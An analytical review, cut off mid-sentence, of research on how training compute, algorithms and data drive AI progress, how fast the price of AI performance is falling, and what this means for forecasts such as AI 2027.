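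These numbers depend heavily on which models the regression includes. The published coefficients imply only 2.2-fold shared progress among the ten major developers, but 51-fold among the larger half of those developers' models, where β falls to 0.467. At that slope, the growth in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 would add 1.7 to the log-odds instead of 2.9. Compute would still be the largest contributor, but would account for about two thirds of the improvement. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because 770 of the models are versions of 211 base models.

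### Diminishing returns

Gundlach and colleagues use a scaling law instead of test scores:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

They compare a leader with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every training run. Both start with that budget, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. Each year hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms multiply its value by 2.8, the rate that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Effective compute on the fixed budget therefore grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The formula then gives these losses above the minimum of 1.7:

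| Year | Leader's budget | Fixed budget: loss above minimum | Leader: loss above minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The gap first widens because the leader moves down the curve faster. It then narrows because the leader has almost no loss left to remove, while the other developer is still improving. If g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and the leader's spending, and α is the exponent of 0.155, the gap peaks after

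t = ln[ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_a)] / (α × ln g_i)

years, or 3.3 years with these values. The smaller exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020 would delay the peak to nine or ten years.

Nobody could spend $110 trillion on a training run, but a leader that spent less would have a smaller advantage, so this limit does not weaken the argument. However, the argument depends on hardware and algorithms continuing to improve for everyone. If much of that improvement comes from the leaders' research spending, a leader that stops investing also slows the developers behind it.

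Gundlach and colleagues present a second version for people who only want to run models. Prices fall so quickly that the same money per token can run a model that is effectively nine times larger each year, so the gap closes much sooner. When they checked this against real models, the results were mixed. Cheap models had rapidly approached the best ones on MMLU-Pro, but the gap between models of a fixed size and the best models seemed constant or growing.

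### How both papers can be right

As Mertens and colleagues found, a developer with more compute always outscores an equally efficient rival, but the regression in *Secret Sauce* shows that the lead shrinks as scores approach 100%. A developer with 100 times the rival's compute has log-odds that are 1.58 higher, whatever the rival's score. If the rival scores 50%, the leader scores 83%, a lead of 33 percentage points. If the rival scores 95%, the leader scores 99%, a lead of 4 points.

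Whether the margin matters depends on the use. In the second case the leader still makes less than a quarter as many mistakes, and a firm that pays for every mistake may care more about that ratio than about the four-point margin. Similarly, the gap between the two losses in the table halves between years 5 and 10, but their ratio rises from 2.7 to 7.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same group, shows when developers converge. If a measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, developers whose compute grows at different exponential rates always converge on it. If it has no maximum, they generally converge only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which very few measures do.

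The length of task that a model can complete has no maximum. Suppose that a task takes n steps, the model fails each step with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task. The longest task it finishes half the time has about

n = 0.69 / ε

steps. A model that fails 1% of steps can manage 69 of them, and one that fails 0.2% can manage about 350. On a single step the two models differ by less than one percentage point, but the better one can take on jobs five times as long. A programmer who checks the work every few minutes would hardly notice the difference, while one who wants to leave the model alone for a day would pay for it.

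The gap between developers can also stop mattering for some purposes, as it did long ago for anyone who only wants a chess program that beats people. The strongest programs keep improving, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion.

The papers conflict over who benefits from better methods. *Meek Models* assumes that every developer gets the full 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms, but *Secret Sauce* finds that private know-how matters as much as shared progress in making small models efficient. If the developer on the fixed budget gained only 1.5-fold a year from algorithms while the leader still gained 2.8-fold, the largest gap in loss would be 0.37 instead of 0.20, and the gap after ten years would be 0.26 instead of 0.09. The gap would still close eventually, as Fogelson and colleagues point out, but a developer could be out of business by then.

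### Whose compute counts?

Companies rarely publish the training compute of their closed models. For 16 models, including GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates of model size and training data from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. Those estimates imply that training GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, training took between 1 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth to a seventh of the first figure. With the lower estimate, compute would add 1.7 to 2.3 to the log-odds, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would disappear.

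Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai models and again found that compute mattered most at the frontier. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which they put at 10^25.8 FLOP. The formula 6 × N × D gives that figure if N includes all 671 billion of the model's parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-R1, a later model built on V3, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. With that lower figure, compute would account for about 30% of the improvement since Llama 2, instead of about 80%. The 30% is not a proper re-estimate, because correcting every such model would also change β, but the repeated analysis supports that finding much less than it seems to.

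The study's compute figures for small models can also be too low because they leave out compute used to train other models that the small ones learned from. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the efficient model in the table, by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training the result to imitate the original. The study's figure of 10^21.4 FLOP matches the compute needed for that last step, which used 94 billion tokens. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, several times more than Flan-UL2, the model that Minitron supposedly improved on 50-fold. Microsoft, which has one of the two highest developer effects, trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models. Some of what the study attributes to developers' "secret sauce" therefore probably comes from the compute used to train other models.

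Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output, is the most promising way for a developer with little compute to keep up. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asked whether developers could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. Ho doubted that they would invent better methods faster, because testing ideas takes compute too and the richest companies can hire the best researchers. Copying published ideas helps, but the leaders copy them too. Distillation, by contrast, mostly helps developers who are behind. Ho tentatively estimates that it reduces the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold.

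The savings have limits. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 71.5% for R1 to 62.1% for a model with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% for one with 1.5 billion. Distillation also makes the follower depend on the leader, which can keep its best models private. The developer in *Meek Models* doesn't depend on a leader in this way, because it has a fixed budget and improves only through cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

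### Since March 2025

The data in *Secret Sauce* end just as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were becoming dominant. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of these models because they could not measure the compute used while answering. When they included them, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on scale, although compute was still the largest factor.

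The capabilities of later models have tracked training compute less closely. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2 on a combined index of capabilities and was trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4, released about six months earlier, scores 147.4 and was trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 86 times as much. Even if algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, six months of progress would reduce the compute needed only about threefold. Epoch calls the Grok figure speculative and considers the model inefficient for its size, so this comparison is an extreme case. Still, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026)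 that algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities.

The claim that compute explains 80% to 90% of frontier performance is therefore best read as a rough description of 2023 and 2024, and the figure is probably too high even for those years. Compute can still matter, because companies also use it for experiments to find better methods, and these figures for training runs exclude those experiments.

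### Universities

Universities have much smaller budgets than AI companies, and FutureTech researchers have studied how this affects science. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), which Thompson co-wrote, used data on 650 models and found that purely academic teams had become rarer in research that needs a lot of compute, especially research on the large general-purpose models that others adapt.

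Academics have instead turned to open models that companies had already trained. This gives them far better systems than they could build, much as *Meek Models* would suggest, but companies decide which systems outsiders can examine. *The Compute Divide* warns that academia will probably scrutinise the most advanced models less as a result. Companies also change their minds about openness. Meta's chief executive published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but by 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first.

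### The gap in December 2026

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, generally have less compute than the leading closed companies. The gap between the two groups is therefore the most closely watched measure of whether developers with less compute are catching up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated the gap by finding the first public closed model to match each open model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

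The gap can be wider on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at four months for general capabilities in early 2026, but at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* names GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model for computer security in October. Britain's AI Security Institute had put the gap in that field at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). All these comparisons use released models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

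At the growth rates in *Meek Models*, a developer that never raised its spending would fall further and further behind, advancing at about half the leader's pace and trailing by almost a year and a half after three years. But the major open models in Raschka's comparison, from Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to Amazon Ergo in December 2026, were only two to six months behind when they came out. Their developers must have increased their own compute, learned from the leaders' models, or both. The open-weight gap is therefore weak evidence about whether diminishing returns alone would let a poorly funded developer catch up.

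The difference in what the models can do can also grow while the lag stays the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones on the length of software task they can complete with a 50% success rate, as measured by the testing organisation METR. With that lag, closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. When the best closed model can handle one-hour tasks, the difference is about 25 minutes, and when it can handle twelve-hour tasks, the difference is about five hours.

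For dangerous abilities, how soon an open model becomes good enough may matter more than the size of the lead. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which only a few large organisations have a capability and regulators can still focus on them. They argue that rules covering only training runs above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP will miss the smaller models that later reach the same level. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and use it this way, even if closed models are more capable.

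## How fast is the price of a given level of AI performance falling?

How widely people use a new AI capability depends on what it costs to run, which can be measured in three ways. The price per token is what a provider charges, usually quoted per million tokens. The price per task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. The price of a level of performance is the least a buyer can pay for a given score from any model on sale.

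The price per token and the price of a given level of performance can move in opposite directions. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). By December, GPT-5.2 could reach that score with about 5 million. Each token cost about three times as much, but the total cost was only about a third as high.

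### Joining old prices to scores

For this reason Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of running a whole benchmark. The four researchers, all at FutureTech, took token prices from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models. The prices run from April 2024 to October 2025, and the researchers used the lowest that any provider charged for each model. Epoch AI's benchmark database gave them each model's score and the number of tokens it had used. They then calculated:

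benchmark price = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The calculation covers three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software). A model gets a new entry each time its price changes, so GPQA Diamond has 138 prices for 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified has only 21 for 19. The researchers left out price increases, which usually happened because cheap providers had stopped offering an old model. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of technical progress, but it tends to make the measured fall in price steeper.

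A buyer who wants a certain score will normally choose the cheapest model that reaches it. For their main estimates, the researchers therefore dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. They fitted this regression to the rest:

ln(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t

Here s is the score as a fraction and t is the date in years. Because the regression holds the score constant, β₂ gives the change in the price of a fixed level of performance, which falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. On GPQA Diamond β₂ was about −1.67, a 5.3-fold fall. The table gives the yearly factors, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets:

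| Benchmark | Cheapest models for their score | Cheapest open models | All models | All open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) | 1.2 (0.6 to 2.4) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) | 2.7 (1.4 to 5.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) | too few models |

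The study's main result, that the price falls five- to tenfold a year, comes from the first column. The software estimate is so uncertain that it is consistent with no fall at all.

Dropping the beaten models makes a large difference. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of those models often had other goals, such as speed or a skill the benchmark doesn't test. But the filter itself also steepens the trend. A late model stays in the data only if no earlier one beat it on both price and performance, while an early model has few rivals. Even if typical prices never changed, the record low would drift down as more models came out. The first two columns are a good guide to what a careful buyer can get, but they measure the technology's rate of improvement less reliably.

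### Removing competition and cheaper chips

Prices can also fall because providers accept lower profits. Anyone with suitable chips can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore used the price trend for open models. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which they assumed lowers costs by 30% a year.

If reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond with the cheapest open model costs $100, a year later it costs $100 / 4.6, or about $22. Cheaper hardware alone would have lowered the cost to $70. The researchers attribute the remaining fall from $70 to $22, a factor of 3.2, to better algorithms. The same calculation for the mathematics test gives a factor of 3.3.

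The hardware correction contains a small error. It relies on Epoch AI's figure of a 30% yearly gain in computing per dollar, which lowers costs by 23%, not 30%. Using the 23% figure raises the algorithmic gain to 3.5-fold. The gain would be 4.3-fold if the speed of running a model depended entirely on memory bandwidth, which Del Sozzo and colleagues found had improved by only 7.8% a year per dollar. Both estimates are well within the study's interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

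The assumption about profits matters more. If providers of open models had started with a 50% profit margin and lost it to competition over 18 months, that alone would have lowered prices 1.6-fold a year, and the algorithmic gain would be about 2.0-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold. There is some evidence of such competition among closed models. Among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, the lowest price dropped suddenly, but open models showed no matching drop.

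"Algorithmic" is also used broadly here, to include distillation, storing parameters with fewer bits and scheduling users' requests so that chips sit idle less often. The 3.2-fold gain is close to the roughly threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, but the two are not interchangeable. If a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute, cutting that compute to a third makes the model only about 1.7 times smaller. The rest of the 3.2-fold gain would have to come from methods that make models cheaper to run.

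In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli uses the 3.2-fold estimate as the main input on efficiency. Because that estimate rests on a few open models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates from training, which gives a lower figure of 2.5-fold.

### The earlier estimates

The same team had first published an estimated fall of three- to tenfold a year on the forum LessWrong. In that post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues used two methods. When they followed the cheapest open models within bands of MMLU-Pro scores, prices per token fell 7- to 28-fold a year, averaging about 12-fold. A regression on models scoring 40% to 70% gave a fall of only three- to fourfold a year. They used mid-2025 prices for old and new models alike, so every model ran on current hardware and they did not need to correct for cheaper chips.

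One commenter doubted that an open model's lowest price reflects its running cost, because providers also price by response speed. Gundlach and colleagues replied that using the cheapest provider should reduce this problem, though they knew of no data that would settle the question. Another commenter asked for more benchmarks, and the team said they had tried three others and found broadly similar but noisier results, with only two models in the highest GPQA band.

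Epoch AI earlier reported much faster falls in the price per token, from 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the score required. The top of that range seems to come from four models over seven months. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, and in December a small model called Phi 4 matched its GPQA score for $0.12. On Epoch's fitted line, the price fell 53-fold over the seven months, a pace equivalent to about 900-fold a year.

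*The Price of Progress* has many more models per benchmark and counts the tokens they use. Counting tokens lowers the estimate because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that their data start too late to include the steep early price falls of a new technology. That explanation is less convincing because Epoch found the fastest falls in the most recent year of its data. Epoch has since accepted that its older trend is poor evidence about reasoning models.

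### Why the best models cost more to use

The best available performance became more expensive even as the price of a given level of performance fell. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year on the three benchmarks, although each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models. Both trends can occur together because a better score can require more inference. For example, if the price of inference falls tenfold but a better score takes 100 times as much inference, the best score costs ten times more.

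Some of the extra inference goes to longer reasoning. Agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a code editor, add another cost because the model normally has to process everything that has happened so far at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, for example, then over 50 steps the model writes or receives 100,000 tokens but rereads about 2.5 million. Over 100 steps it rereads about 9.9 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the rereading.

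Running SWE-bench Verified once cost thousands of dollars for some models. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but these "cached" tokens still made up a significant part of the benchmark's cost. The researchers had no historical prices for cached tokens, so they used current ones, which is another reason to treat the software estimate with caution.

Some of the progress in benchmark scores came from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, the record improved 48% faster than scores adjusted for cost, and progress within a fixed budget levelled off. The difference was much smaller for software (12%) and mathematics (14%). On the mathematics test, $0.10 could buy about the same score as $1.00 had three months earlier.

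The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the rising cost of inference will be a lasting burden because it recurs with every use. Epoch AI replied that the burden is temporary for any given task. If a job costs $50,000 when a model can first do it, and costs fall tenfold a year, the job will cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. This helps firms whose needs stay the same, but firms that always want the best available model keep paying the higher price.

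Epoch also expects these savings to have limits. Very small models may be unable to do general agentic work however well developers train them, and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in less familiar situations.

### Prices in 2026

By the newest estimate, the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than FutureTech estimated. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the price had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In a summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the price fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

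The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. In their main example, which comes from the fast early period, the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year. It went from 30 cents a question with a model in OpenAI's o3 series in January 2025 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

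This slowdown may also explain an odd result in *The Price of Progress*. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Models had also reached the high scores most recently, so a capability's newness may matter more than its difficulty. A firm that needs only what models could already do two years ago should therefore expect prices to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

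Across the whole market, prices have fallen much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from many benchmarks. After adjusting for capability, the price per token fell by about 40% (1.7-fold) a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Average list prices rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models entering at similar prices. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when several strong models came out. There was no measurable fall from January to July 2026.

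Zhu estimates how price varies with capability across all the models on sale, while Roodman tracks only the cheapest way to reach a given score, so their rates can differ. Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Removing six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but under one method it lowered the estimated yearly price decline from about 55% to 32%. Zhu also found no clear decline in the price per completed task, but this is weak evidence against Roodman's result because it applies token counts from mid-2026 to every earlier month and covers only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch's data.

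Businesses can also save by choosing cheaper models. The price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, according to figures from the spending platform Ramp in Fortune (2026). Some of that fall probably came from switching to cheaper models, since frontier models' share of usage dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% in September.

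Readers of Roodman and Bye's article raised two further objections. Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors' money may explain part of the fall in prices. But a constant subsidy would make AI look cheaper than it is without changing the rate of decline. Companies would have to halve their prices relative to their costs every year to make a true sixfold fall look like a 13-fold one. The other reader objected that a benchmark price leaves out the cost of retries and of having a person approve the work. This reader expected the full price of finished work to fall much more slowly.

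## What does this research imply for forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters often extend the trends in compute, algorithms and prices to estimate when AI will gain some new ability. Two FutureTech papers give reasons to expect those trends to weaken. Together they make this argument:

- Extra training compute has produced most of the gains at the frontier.
- Better algorithms deliver much of their benefit only when compute grows.
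- Compute may not keep growing as fast as it has.
- Progress may therefore slow, and better algorithms may not make up the difference.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute, and they say it is uncertain whether compute will keep growing at past rates. If it doesn't, they expect frontier progress to slow significantly. Gundlach and colleagues add that energy, chip supply or regulation could limit compute, and that algorithmic progress would then slow too. Neither paper estimates when progress might slow or by how much.

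The claims about compute and algorithms are partly independent. If compute drives most of the progress, a slowdown in compute matters directly. If algorithms drive it, the slowdown matters only to the extent that algorithms need growing compute. The table shows how much depends on that. It gives the yearly growth in effective compute under two extreme assumptions:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Algorithms improve threefold a year at any scale | No new inventions, but the transformer's advantage grows with scale |
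|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 12.3-fold | 7.1-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 7.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| None | 3-fold | None |

Gundlach and colleagues cite the 4.1-fold rate as an estimate for notable models. The right-hand column uses their exponents, with the LSTM as the baseline, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The two columns differ most if compute stops growing, because effective compute then does not grow at all in the right-hand column but triples every year in the other.

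### The forecasts in dispute

Gundlach and colleagues name two forecasts that they think assume efficiency improves smoothly regardless of the level of compute. One is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, by September 2027, make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The other is Epoch AI's GATE, which models how investment in AI leads to automation and economic growth.

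Both forecasts do more than extend a trend line. In GATE, efficiency depends on research spending and has a ceiling, and *AI 2027* treats the compute available for experiments as a limit on the speed of research. But both convert better algorithms into a multiplier on compute, and the disputed assumption is that this multiplier doesn't depend on the size of the training run.

This matters most for *AI 2027*, because its unit of measurement is "a year's worth of algorithmic progress". If much of a typical year's measured progress came from using known methods in larger training runs, AI researchers who think 50 times as fast could not reproduce it in a week, since the runs would not have grown by then. They would have to find new methods that work at the existing scale.

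### Anthropic's training compute

Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan attributed recent gains in capability mainly to algorithmic progress. The compute figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

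Comparing this with GPT-4 shows the problem for the slowdown argument. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a Claude model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP used at most five times as much. If compute had grown 4.1-fold a year, it would have increased 69-fold in three years. With Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, a fivefold increase makes the transformer's advantage over the LSTM only about 1.9 times larger. That is far too little to explain the difference between GPT-4 and a frontier model of 2026, so most of the gain must have come from something else.

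But the phrase "most Claude models" allows for exceptions, as a reply to backslashN pointed out, and the largest models are the most likely exceptions. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos, quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP to train. That would be about 50 times GPT-4's compute after three years, or growth of about 3.7-fold a year, close to the old trend. The compute for a model's own training run also excludes the compute used to train any larger model whose output it learned from. Kaplan's figures therefore show that compute is a poor guide to the capability of most frontier models, but they don't establish how much compute the very best model needed.

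Mertens and colleagues could not have seen this pattern, because their data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. Their outside estimates of compute may also have misled them, since Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives scores from Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137.

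Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though the models cost more to run. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time of that switch. The exception was an index built from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not targeted. These findings are consistent with what the FutureTech papers found about pre-training, but a forecast based on pre-training alone would have missed one of the largest sources of progress after 2024.

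### OpenAI's loss curve

Pre-training also sped up, at least at OpenAI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published data on how well the company's base models predict a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. In their fit, the models' prediction loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Radar Digital reports METR's range for the acceleration as four- to tenfold.

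A scaling law would lead one to expect the loss to fall more slowly over time, because each further reduction takes more compute than the one before. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute must have grown at least seven times as fast.

However, the old rate was unusually slow. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differed little in pre-training, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pre-training runs for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it benefited all at once from two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity. If that is right, the sevenfold figure compares a burst of delayed progress with the slow period before it, and the rate should drop once OpenAI has used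 up the accumulated gains.

There are also doubts about the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out text is small. Indices of the finished models' capabilities did not accelerate as much. METR hypothesises that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain the mismatch, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

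Anyone who expected pre-training to slow in 2026 was wrong about OpenAI. It is harder to tell whether the group's reasoning was wrong, because a fall in loss doesn't show how much came from larger runs and how much from better methods. If most of it came from larger runs, the episode supports the claim that compute drives progress. The group's own data could not have shown signs of the break, because the latest models in Mertens and colleagues' data predate it by 11 months, and Gundlach and colleagues examined methods invented up to 2023.

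### Better data and more chips

The clearest evidence that progress can continue without larger training runs comes from work on training data. Patel and Han held compute at 10^19 FLOP and measured a 12-fold gain from better text between 2019 and 2025, or about 1.5-fold a year. That falls between the two extremes in the table's bottom row. Gundlach and colleagues trained all the models in their scaling experiments on the same web text, so they could not have detected this gain.

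The gain from data may not last, though. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Later collections drew on the whole web and used trained classifiers to choose the best pages, a change developers can make only once. Patel and Han note that further gains may depend on text written by models, which they did not test.

Epoch AI's October 2026 figures, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, give some support to the claim that compute growth will slow. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. None of FutureTech's studies of algorithms measured chip sales, but two of them included warnings of such a slowdown.

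AI progress has so far not slowed along with growth in chip sales. Chip sales are only loosely tied to the size of the largest training run, because a company can devote more of its chips to one model. If the largest run uses 1% of a year's new capacity, and its compute grows 4.1-fold a year while new capacity grows 2.5-fold, it would need all of the new capacity after about nine years. Money or electricity could run short much sooner, but slower growth in chip sales does not immediately force training to slow down. Even 2.5-fold growth is fast, so the years since 2023 are little evidence of what would happen if compute stopped growing.

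### Research that relies on computers

An earlier FutureTech study, *Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D* (2024), points towards faster progress, at least in the economy as a whole. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson asked how economic growth would change if scientists in every field came to rely on deep learning. They used research on two computer-vision tasks to estimate an "idea production function", a formula that relates discoveries to the researchers and equipment behind them. Equipment, here mostly computing power, contributed a much larger share than it does in traditional research.

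That matters because equipment can accumulate faster than people. The number of scientists depends on the population, while a richer economy can buy more computers for each of them. If those computers lead to discoveries that make the economy richer still, it can buy more again. A simple version of the standard growth model shows the effect:

g = n / (1 − φ − α)

Here g is long-run productivity growth, n is the growth in the number of researchers, and α is the share of equipment in research. φ is the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries, and is negative if ideas get harder to find. As an illustration, if φ is zero, increasing α from 0.1 to 0.5 raises g by 80%, from 1.1n to 2n. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that American productivity growth would rise to between 1.7 and 2 times its average over the previous 70 years.

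The estimate assumes that biology, engineering and every other field would come to resemble computer vision, where experiments run entirely on computers. Chemists who have to wait for reactions, or drug companies that have to wait for clinical trials, would gain less from extra computing power. The study also describes scientists who use AI as a tool, not AI systems that replace them. The estimate is therefore better read as a scenario for widespread adoption than as a forecast.

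Its finding about equipment implies that heavy use of computing power lets AI research speed up as companies buy more chips, but also makes the research more vulnerable if they cannot.

### Can AI researchers do without more compute?

In *AI 2027*, AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems then do the research faster. This is called an intelligence explosion, or a software intelligence explosion if it happens without much growth in hardware. It would break the link between compute and progress that the slowdown argument depends on.

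Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code as of May 2026. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa calculates from this, in METR's *Notes*, that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects AI's growing role in research to speed up progress even without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

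*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is one part of research labour, and researchers also need compute to test their ideas. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a statement from Anthropic, which interviewed the people behind the large advances in Mythos and concluded that the AI models available at the time had not significantly helped them.

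Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that makes the role of compute explicit:

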